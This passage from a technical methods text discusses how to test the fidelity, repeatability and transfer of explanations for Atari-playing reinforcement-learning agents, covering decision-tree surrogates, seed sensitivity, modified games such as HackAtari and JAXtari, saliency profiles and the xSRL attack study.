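The formula has two other weaknesses. It treats an increase in attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 as a huge change because the value has doubled, although the feature hardly matters in either state. As printed, it also does not require the agent to act the same way in both states, so it can penalise a method for correctly reporting a change of behaviour. A better test compares only pairs of states in which the agent's action and its action values are nearly the same. Consecutive frames from recorded games supply many such pairs, all from states that really occur.

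### Two faithful trees with different questions

For trees, an evaluator can compare predictions or questions. Suppose two trees come from separate batches of Pong games, and each matches the agent on 95 per cent of the same 1,000 states. Tree A is wrong in 50 states and tree B in 50, so there are at most 100 states in which either is wrong. In the other 900, both choose the agent's action and therefore match each other. In general,

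agreement between A and B ≥ fidelity of A + fidelity of B − 1.

The bound holds only if both fidelities are measured on the same states, and it weakens quickly as fidelity falls. Two trees that each have 70 per cent fidelity may agree with each other in as few as 40 per cent of states.

High agreement between faithful trees therefore tells us little new. If each tree matches the agent in 95 per cent of states, the two must agree in at least 90 per cent. With two possible actions and independent mistakes, they will agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of states, barely more than that minimum. Comparing their predictions is informative on other states, such as those from games with unusual starts.

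The bound does not cover the questions in the trees. Suppose the only question in tree A is whether the ball is above the paddle, and the only question in tree B is whether the paddle is already moving up. The agent usually follows the ball smoothly, so both trees are right in 900 of 1,000 states. In 50 states the agent reverses direction to follow the ball, and only A is right. In the other 50 it carries on past the ball, and only B is right. Each tree has 95 per cent fidelity, yet they have no question in common, and a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether the agent uses the ball. To decide between them, the evaluator can intervene by moving the ball to the other side of the paddle and leaving the paddle's motion unchanged. A predicts that the agent will then reverse, and B predicts that it will not.

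Studies that count shared questions differ in how strictly they define a match. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) treated two trees as the same only if every question used the same feature and threshold. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) ignored the thresholds. Both rules count two trees as different if they contain the same questions in a different order, even when the trees choose the same action in every state. The share of trees that use each feature in their first two or three levels is also worth reporting.

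### Why CART changes its questions

CART chooses the question with the lowest impurity, even if the difference is tiny. When two features are strongly correlated, they divide the states almost equally well. One batch of games may give impurities of 0.170 and 0.171, and the next batch may reverse them. A different first question sends different states down each branch, so all the later questions can change too.

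The best measurements of this repeatability come from classifiers. Zhou, Xu and Hooker took a random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, which classified breast tumours, and distilled it into a single tree. Its inputs included the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which rise and fall together. They kept the forest fixed and distilled it 100 times, using a fresh sample of 1,000 artificial cases for each run. The most common tree appeared in only 11 per cent of the runs. When they let the sample grow to as many as 100,000 cases, one tree appeared in 94 per cent of the runs.

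Zhou, Zhou and Hooker had found the same on eight data sets. Repeating the process 100 times produced between 70 and 100 different trees when the samples were nine times the size of the original training data, and between 4 and 41 when up to 500,000 cases were used for each question. In a separate simulation, the trees matched the forest about 95 per cent of the time on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 cases per question to a million hardly changed that figure. But all 100 repetitions gave the same tree only at the limit of a million, so the fidelity score did not reveal the instability at lower limits.

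Large trees are especially hard to reproduce exactly. A full tree with five levels has 31 questions, and if each has a 95 per cent chance of recurring, the whole tree recurs only about 20 per cent of the time (0.95³¹).

The size of sample needed depends on how close the competing trees are. Zhou, Xu and Hooker derive the condition

n > 2z²σ² / d²,

where d is the difference between the two trees' average errors, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from case to case, and z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk of choosing the other tree next time. Suppose one tree disagrees with the agent in 5.0 per cent of states and another in 5.5 per cent, and exactly one of them is wrong in 6 per cent. Then d = 0.005, σ² is about 0.06, and the evaluator needs about 13,000 states. If the gap were a tenth as wide, the number would be 1.3 million. The formula assumes independent cases, so the evaluator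 needs more if the states are neighbours in the same games.

There are three ways to respond to this instability, and they achieve different things.

- Fixing the data and the random seed makes CART return the same tree every time. This lets other people check the work, but it only hides the instability, because another batch of games might still give another tree.
- Collecting more states reduces the instability itself. With an agent, that means playing more games, which is safer than adding noise to recorded states as both tree studies did with their data. But a large sample can make the choice of radius over perimeter repeatable without making it meaningful, and the reader may wrongly conclude that perimeter does not matter.
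- Reporting several trees, with the share of runs that produced each, shows the reader which features are interchangeable. It makes the explanation longer.

Bastani and colleagues' VIPER method can vary more between runs than a single CART tree, because its new games and its resampling also involve chance. An evaluator can see how much of the variation comes from the games by comparing reruns of the whole procedure with reruns that keep the games fixed.

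All this matters less if the tree will replace the agent, as Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out.

### Agents trained from different seeds

Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the random seed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 2018 experiments by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. Agents with such different scores must behave differently, so their explanations should differ too.

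The clearest comparison of the two kinds of seed comes from education, in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025). Swamy trained networks to predict from click records whether students would pass an online course. A program explained each prediction by searching for the smallest change to the student's record that would reverse the prediction. For each of four courses, Swamy explained the predictions for 100 students, first using five networks trained from different seeds, and then using one network and running the explanation program with five different seeds.

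Feature importance varied much more with the networks' seeds than with the explanation program's seeds, which had almost no effect in two of the courses. In one course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 for one network and 0 for another, though all five networks were about equally accurate. An evaluator who reran only the explanation program would have called these explanations stable.

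In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) reported a similar effect in text classifiers. On average, 40 to 60 per cent of the most important items, such as words, differed between networks trained from different seeds.

Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so neither study shows whether the differences between explanations were errors. The taxi experiment comes closer to showing this, because Gross and colleagues checked whether the networks behaved identically. They trained all 100 networks to imitate the same optimal driver, so this was not reinforcement learning. A verification program then confirmed that 82 of them visited the same states and took the same actions when the task was to complete five jobs. Only 21 of the 82 had exactly the same ranking of features as any other network.

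The networks disagree less than that suggests, because an exact match fails even if two networks only swap the ninth and tenth features. Those 21 networks all have the same top five features, though the other 61 may differ more.

Some of the differences may also be real. The program compared behaviour only in states that the taxis reached during five jobs. When the task was seven jobs, five of the drivers it had found identical had chances of success ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the rankings could have predicted which ones would fail.

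*Why2Speak* (2026) provides a small, direct test of repeatability for policies trained by reinforcement learning. It scored how much a policy's behaviour depended on the thing being tested, compared with control changes. Three training runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each score was statistically significant within its own run, but the direction of the effect differed between runs. A narrow confidence interval for one agent is therefore weak evidence about the next agent trained in the same way.

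When explanations differ between agents, an evaluator can test whether the agents themselves differ by changing the disputed feature in the same set of states for each agent. Suppose the saliency maps mark the opponent's paddle for one Pong agent but not for another. If moving that paddle changes the first agent's action in 60 of 200 states and the second's in 4, the difference between the maps reflects a real difference between the agents. If it changes both agents' actions equally often, at least one of the maps is misleading.

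### Methods that repeat perfectly

An explanation can be consistent without explaining anything about the agent. A program that highlights whatever moves on the screen, without consulting the network, will pass the first and third checks perfectly because it gives the same map on every rerun and for every agent. It will usually do well on nearly identical states too. A tree with a single leaf that always outputs "stay still" is just as consistent.

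Consistency counts in a method's favour only after the method has passed a fidelity test. Scrambling the network's weights is a quick sanity check that catches methods whose explanations don't depend on the network.

Even a method that uses the network can produce explanations that are consistent but useless. "Episode finished" ranked first for all 21 of the taxi networks with shared rankings. That quantity presumably keeps the same value while the taxi is driving, so it cannot explain why the taxi turns left at one moment and right at the next.

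## Testing whether results carry over to other games and changed conditions

Pong has few objects, few useful actions and an opponent that follows a simple rule. Any of these could make its agents unusually easy to explain, so an explanation method that does well on Pong may fail on other games. An evaluator therefore repeats the fidelity tests on other games, then changes the conditions within each game.

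### Choosing the games and the agents

*Endpoint Replay* (2026), a study of how agents store past experience, gives a reason for each of its 12 Atari games. Five were chosen because scores on them track the average over all Atari games. The other seven each present a particular difficulty, such as delayed rewards in Pong and unpredictable ghosts in Ms. Pacman. An evaluator of explanations should also choose games for the difficulties they present, because the five games that predict how well agents play may not predict how well explanation methods work.

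*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) sorts 15 games into six kinds: shooting, platform, maze, paddle-and-ball, sports and racing, and exploration with rare rewards. Ms. Pacman is the only maze game. If a method failed on it, nobody could tell whether the method has trouble with mazes or just with Ms. Pacman, so it is better to include at least two games of each kind. To test explanations, the games should also differ in the number of actions and in whether the state is a picture or a list of named quantities.

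Each game needs several agents. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained every algorithm with five random seeds on each of 13 Atari games. Some of the agents should be weak, and saving copies partway through training is an easy way to get them. People often want an explanation because an agent has made a mistake, but some methods assume that mistakes are rare. RICE's mask, for example, relies on random actions being no better than the agent's own.

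### Putting the scores on one scale

A return of 20 is nearly perfect in Pong and close to nothing in Kangaroo. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, handle this with the usual human-normalised score,

(A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's score, R a random player's and H a human expert's. For a surrogate, the agent's return takes the place of H, and the surrogate's return takes the place of A.

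Subtracting the random score matters most where returns can be negative. The VIPER variant that scored −7.6 on Pong has a raw ratio of −36 per cent to its agent's 21.0, which has no clear meaning. A random player loses nearly every point. If it scores −21, the tree closed 13.4 points of the 42-point gap between random play and the agent, or 32 per cent. When the agent barely beats random play, the denominator is close to zero and the formula breaks down, so the raw returns are more useful.

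### ReShap's nine combinations

Qian and colleagues tested three kinds of surrogate on agents trained with three algorithms in three games. The algorithms were DQN, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and A2C (advantage actor-critic), the last two of which learn action probabilities directly. The games were Ms. Pacman (9 actions), RoadRunner (18) and LunarLander (4).

An earlier version of the method, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, fitted surrogates to a few states on the boundaries between actions, only 36 in Ms. Pacman. ReShap uses every state the agent visits in the recorded games. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

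| Game | Algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

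Two of the nine combinations are missing because their agents chose the same action in every recorded state. These were the A2C agents for Ms. Pacman (173,506 states) and RoadRunner (278,159 states). Any surrogate that can output a constant, such as a tree with a single leaf, matches such an agent perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard these results, which would have raised the averages. Evaluators should count how often an agent takes each action before fitting a surrogate. The recordings appear to use only each agent's most probable action, so sampling from its probabilities might have produced behaviour worth explaining.

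Linear regression comes last in every row because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, a problem that has little to do with the games. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. A prediction halfway between left and right is therefore 2, which fires the main engine. The formula can also misrepresent the agent. For the DQN agent, Shapley values rank vertical speed as the most influential feature, but the linear formula gives it a weight of −0.03, compared with −1.19 for altitude.

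The other two surrogates are harder to rank. The tree earns more in four of the seven rows and logistic regression in three. But logistic regression has the higher average return, at 100 per cent against 83 per cent for the tree, counting "about 100" as 100. Its lead depends on the last row, where the agent is weak. Without that row, the tree averages 90 per cent and logistic regression 84 per cent.

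In that row, the tree earned less than logistic regression even though it agreed with the agent more often. The size of the gap in return depends on the scale. If the agent earned 50 and a random pilot earns −200, the tree would have earned about 23 and the regression about 99. Measured from the random pilot's return, the tree recovers 89 per cent of the agent's performance and the regression 120 per cent, a much smaller gap than the one between 45.6 and 198.4.

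Qian and colleagues conclude in their discussion that neither the tree nor logistic regression dominates, and the table supports this, although they write in their abstract that trees generally outperform both alternatives. Such mixed results are common. Huber and colleagues found that the best saliency method changes from game to game, and Kohler and colleagues found that no class of policy is best on every task.

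For these reasons, a study should print the result for every game and agent before any average. It should then recompute the ranking with each game left out in turn, and call a method better only if it stays ahead every time. Many Atari studies report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results. This limits the effect of an extreme score like 198.4, but it would also discard most of the evidence from the tree's two worst rows, which a prospective user needs to see.

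ReShap's evidence on readability does not carry over even to its own trees. The printed trees have three levels, but the scores come from the full trees. The study's 50 participants also probably read the old Ms. Pacman tree, from the 2025 version. They answered questions about features 2, 4 and 12, with values in the thousands, which fit that tree. The new tree's worked example uses features 7, 11 and 13, with thresholds of about 20 or less.

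### An agent with nothing consistent to explain

When an explanation method fails after a change in the game, the cause may be the agent. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case from the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. The team trained a DQN agent on Amidar until it regularly finished most or all of the first level. The agent appeared to dodge enemies cleverly, sometimes turning into a side street at the last moment. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have gone straight on".

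Their explanation tool produced nothing sensible, because the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations. After a long search for errors in the tool, they began to suspect the agent. They ran it with fewer enemies or none, with parts of the board already painted, and with the player moved elsewhere. Its score fell sharply each time. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations.

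One explanation of the agent's actions is that it repeats moves it learned for this exact board, which correctly predicts that it will fail on a changed board. Druce and colleagues could not find an explanation in terms of enemies and unpainted patches, but they go too far in calling the actions fundamentally unexplainable.

They then checked whether other algorithms were less brittle. In CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels, PPO handled 90 per cent of unfamiliar levels after training on 10,000, and DQN handled 80 per cent. On cart-pole with unusually varied starts, PPO balanced the pole for 500 steps in 92 per cent of tests and DQN in 82 per cent. MuZero, which plans by predicting the next 50 steps, did best over the first 50 steps but ranked between PPO and DQN at 500.

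### Modified Atari games

Researchers have since built collections of altered games that make such checks routine. *HackAtari* (2024) began with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. By 2025, Blüml and colleagues had more than 224 variations on over 33 games. They make these by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. Most of the changes should make the game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so a harder task cannot explain a large drop in score.

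People each practised one of 15 games and then played both the original and a variation. They improved on 13 of the 15 variations, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pacman with a new maze. Most agents did far worse on most variations. The table shows some of the scores, including those of IMPALA, an algorithm that learns from many games running in parallel.

| Game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
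|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 18 | 9 |
| Pong, opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | −15 | −15 | 6 |
| Kangaroo | 9,669 | 13,525 | 6,244 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Breakout | 123 | 391 | 303 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 144 | 413 | 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Star Gunner | 59,269 | 29,288 | 166,881 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies stay still | 235,031 | 4,244 | 878,106 |

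In Pong, saliency maps failed to reveal a shortcut that agents use. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Some of the same researchers had found in 2024 that agents use this cue. Saliency maps for PPO agents mark the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The maps correctly mark the opponent's paddle, which the agents do use, but they do not show that the agents use it to locate the ball. When the opponent is frozen, the cue disappears and the agents go from winning easily to losing badly.

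Any unfamiliar change to the screen could have caused the same fall. One useful control would be to freeze the opponent only while the ball is moving away from the agent. In Breakout, the brick colours serve as a rough control, because PPO's score holds up with red bricks but not with a red paddle and ball.

If the monkeys are removed from Kangaroo, a score of zero may confirm an explanation of the agent's behavior rather than refute it. The player controls a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey but also earns points by punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. If an agent stays in place to punch monkeys, it should earn almost nothing without them.

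Blüml and colleagues summarise each result as a performance change,

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the agent's and the random player's scores in the original game, and M′ and R′ their scores in the modified one. If a random Pong player scores −21 in both versions, DQN's lead over it shrinks from 40 points to 6, a change of −85 per cent.

IMPALA's average performance over the variations stays above the human expert's, but it loses more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Agents that use decision trees over object features have smaller losses, below 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes barely affect agents that receive object features, but most gameplay changes still reduce their performance.

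JAXtari rewrites the games instead of altering their memory, so researchers can change rules as well as colours. PPO agents trained on its 15 games again lost performance on most modifications, including those that made the game simpler. Delfosse and colleagues report both the signed and the absolute change, because a gain of 50 per cent and a loss of 50 per cent average to zero in the signed change. Ordinary variation between episodes keeps the absolute change above zero even when the modification has no effect. Rerunning the unmodified game shows how much of the absolute change comes from this variation.

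Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so a drop in score is ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately. An evaluator who uses JAXtari must also train the agents in it, because small differences from the original games are enough to break an agent trained elsewhere.

### Comparing saliency across algorithms and rewards

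Researchers can also modify a game to test a prediction drawn from saliency maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns. They trained ten agents with each algorithm on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman.

They added up the saliency that falls on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged it over a fixed set of 50 states instead of inspecting individual maps. They call each object's share the agent's attention to it. Because the states stay the same throughout training, any change in the shares comes from the network. The shares are less suitable for comparing objects, since a wall of bricks covers many more pixels than a ball.

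In Breakout, all four algorithms shifted their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle before their returns improved. Later, DQN and QR-DQN went back to giving the bricks about 60 per cent of their attention, while A2C and PPO gave them about 20 per cent. The researchers attribute part of this difference to the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from.

To test whether this mattered, they recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents attended to much, and this had no measurable effect. Both results matched the predictions drawn from the maps.

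This does not show that A2C and PPO are robust in general, because Beylier and colleagues did not recolour the ball or the paddle. When Blüml and colleagues did, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. The two studies also had different results for DQN, whose score did not fall when Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red. The choice of colour may explain the difference, because Atari agents usually receive greyscale frames, in which red can look much like the original colours. Differences in training could also explain it. A finding about one DQN agent and one recolouring therefore needs repeating with other colours and agents.

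The profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. To measure the separation, Beylier and colleagues computed the distance between every pair of the 40 agents in a game and ranked the 780 distances. The statistic is

R = (average rank of pairs from different algorithms − average rank of pairs from the same algorithm) / 390.

The statistic is about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference, and 1 if every pair of agents trained with the same algorithm is closer together than any pair trained with different ones. It was 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pacman, so agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds had fairly similar profiles. This is reassuring about consistency, although shares for four or five objects are much coarser than a full saliency map.

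A second experiment kept the picture the same and changed the reward. Both versions of Pong had two balls, but only the first ball earned points in one version, while the other also rewarded the agent for hitting the second. The profiles of 50 agents per version separated almost completely (R = 0.97). When the agents could reach only one of the balls, they mostly went for the one they attended to more, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents rewarded only for the first ball still gave the second some attention and sometimes played it, which could not have been inferred from their scores alone.

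The third experiment, in which a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, is less convincing. Agents trained with moving buttons attended to the buttons more than agents trained with fixed ones. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to the sense of where the arm is. But the agents trained with moving buttons scored an average of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others, so they had hardly learned the task. Their greater attention to the buttons does not show that they could use what they saw.

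The main findings for Breakout and the two-ball games held up with three other saliency methods. All of them depend on people choosing the objects in advance. A profile can show that the ball and the opponent's paddle both matter, but not that the agent uses the distance between them.

### Fidelity under attack

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, measured how interfering with an agent affects the fidelity of its explanation. Their method groups similar states and draws the groups as a graph, with arrows for the agent's actions. The graph also shows each group's expected reward and risk of breaking a safety rule. They tested the method mainly on a navigation task where the agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

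Five graphs, tested on about 2,000 steps, predicted the agent's action an average of 63.4 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 42.8 per cent under an attack at a rate of 50 per cent. The actions are continuous, so these percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided the actions into categories.

The explanation's lower score under attack is more likely to come from the attack itself than from an outdated graph, because Shefin and colleagues draw a new graph from the attacked agent's own episodes. The attack replaces some of the agent's actions in high-risk states with actions from a second, hostile policy. Similar states in the same group then lead to different actions, and no graph that predicts one action per group can be right about all of them. If the agent always turns left in a certain group and the attacker turns it right half the time, a perfect description of the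 agent would score only 50 per cent there.

The attack is unlikely to be the only cause of low fidelity. Three agents with added safety measures scored between 31.7 and 34.3 per cent, even though one of them learned the task and the safety rules together instead of handing control to a separate safety policy.

The explanations also helped people less when the agent was unprotected. Among 270 participants, those with the full graph correctly answered 77.4 per cent of questions about agents with safety measures, but 60.4 per cent of questions about attacked agents without them. Participants with a graph that left out the reward and risk estimates did equally well on questions about the unprotected agents.

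### Refitting the surrogate

When a surrogate's agreement drops under new conditions, fitting a second surrogate under those conditions helps locate the problem. The procedure below uses Pong with the frozen opponent.

1. Fit a tree to ordinary games and measure its agreement on ordinary games held back for testing.
2. Run the agent with the frozen opponent, and measure the old tree's agreement on those states.
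3. Fit a new tree to some of the frozen-opponent games, with the same features, size limit and number of episodes. Test it on the rest.
4. Test the new tree on the ordinary games as well.

The label for each state must be the action the agent itself chooses. If an attacker overrides the agent, the executed actions reflect both the agent's choices and the attacker's. Using the agent's own choices as labels for xSRL would show how much of the fall to 42.8 per cent comes from the attacker's moves.

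The invented figures below show four possible outcomes, as percentages of agreement.

| Old tree, ordinary | Old tree, frozen | New tree, frozen | New tree, ordinary | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94 | 95 | 94 | The old explanation still holds |
| 95 | 60 | 94 | 93 | One rule fits both conditions, and the old tree missed it |
| 95 | 60 | 94 | 61 | The agent behaves differently in each condition |
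| 95 | 60 | 62 | 58 | A tree of this kind cannot describe the agent with the opponent frozen |

The first outcome can occur even if the agent's score collapses. A tree that moves the paddle to the height of the opponent's paddle will miss the ball whenever the agent does, so its return should fall with the agent's. If the agent starts losing and the surrogate keeps winning, the surrogate has left out the weakness that makes the agent lose.

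In the second case, the old tree might follow the ball while the agent follows the opponent's paddle. The two rules give nearly the same moves in ordinary games, so the difference shows only when the opponent is frozen. In the third case, the network has not changed, but its new inputs produce different behaviour. Each tree is then a fair description of how the agent behaves under one set of conditions, and the user needs both.

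The fourth outcome needs one more test. The evaluator can train an ordinary neural network to predict the agent's choices in the frozen-opponent games, with the full screen as input. If the network predicts them well, the tree is missing a feature or has too few questions. If the network also fails, even with plenty of data, the agent's choices may be as erratic as those of the DARPA team's agent.

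The evaluator should check whether the agent gets stuck in the changed game and repeats a single action, because any surrogate will then match it, as with the A2C agents in ReShap. The evaluator should also refit the tree to a fresh batch of ordinary games, because a difference between the trees from the ordinary and changed games means little if two trees from ordinary games differ just as much.
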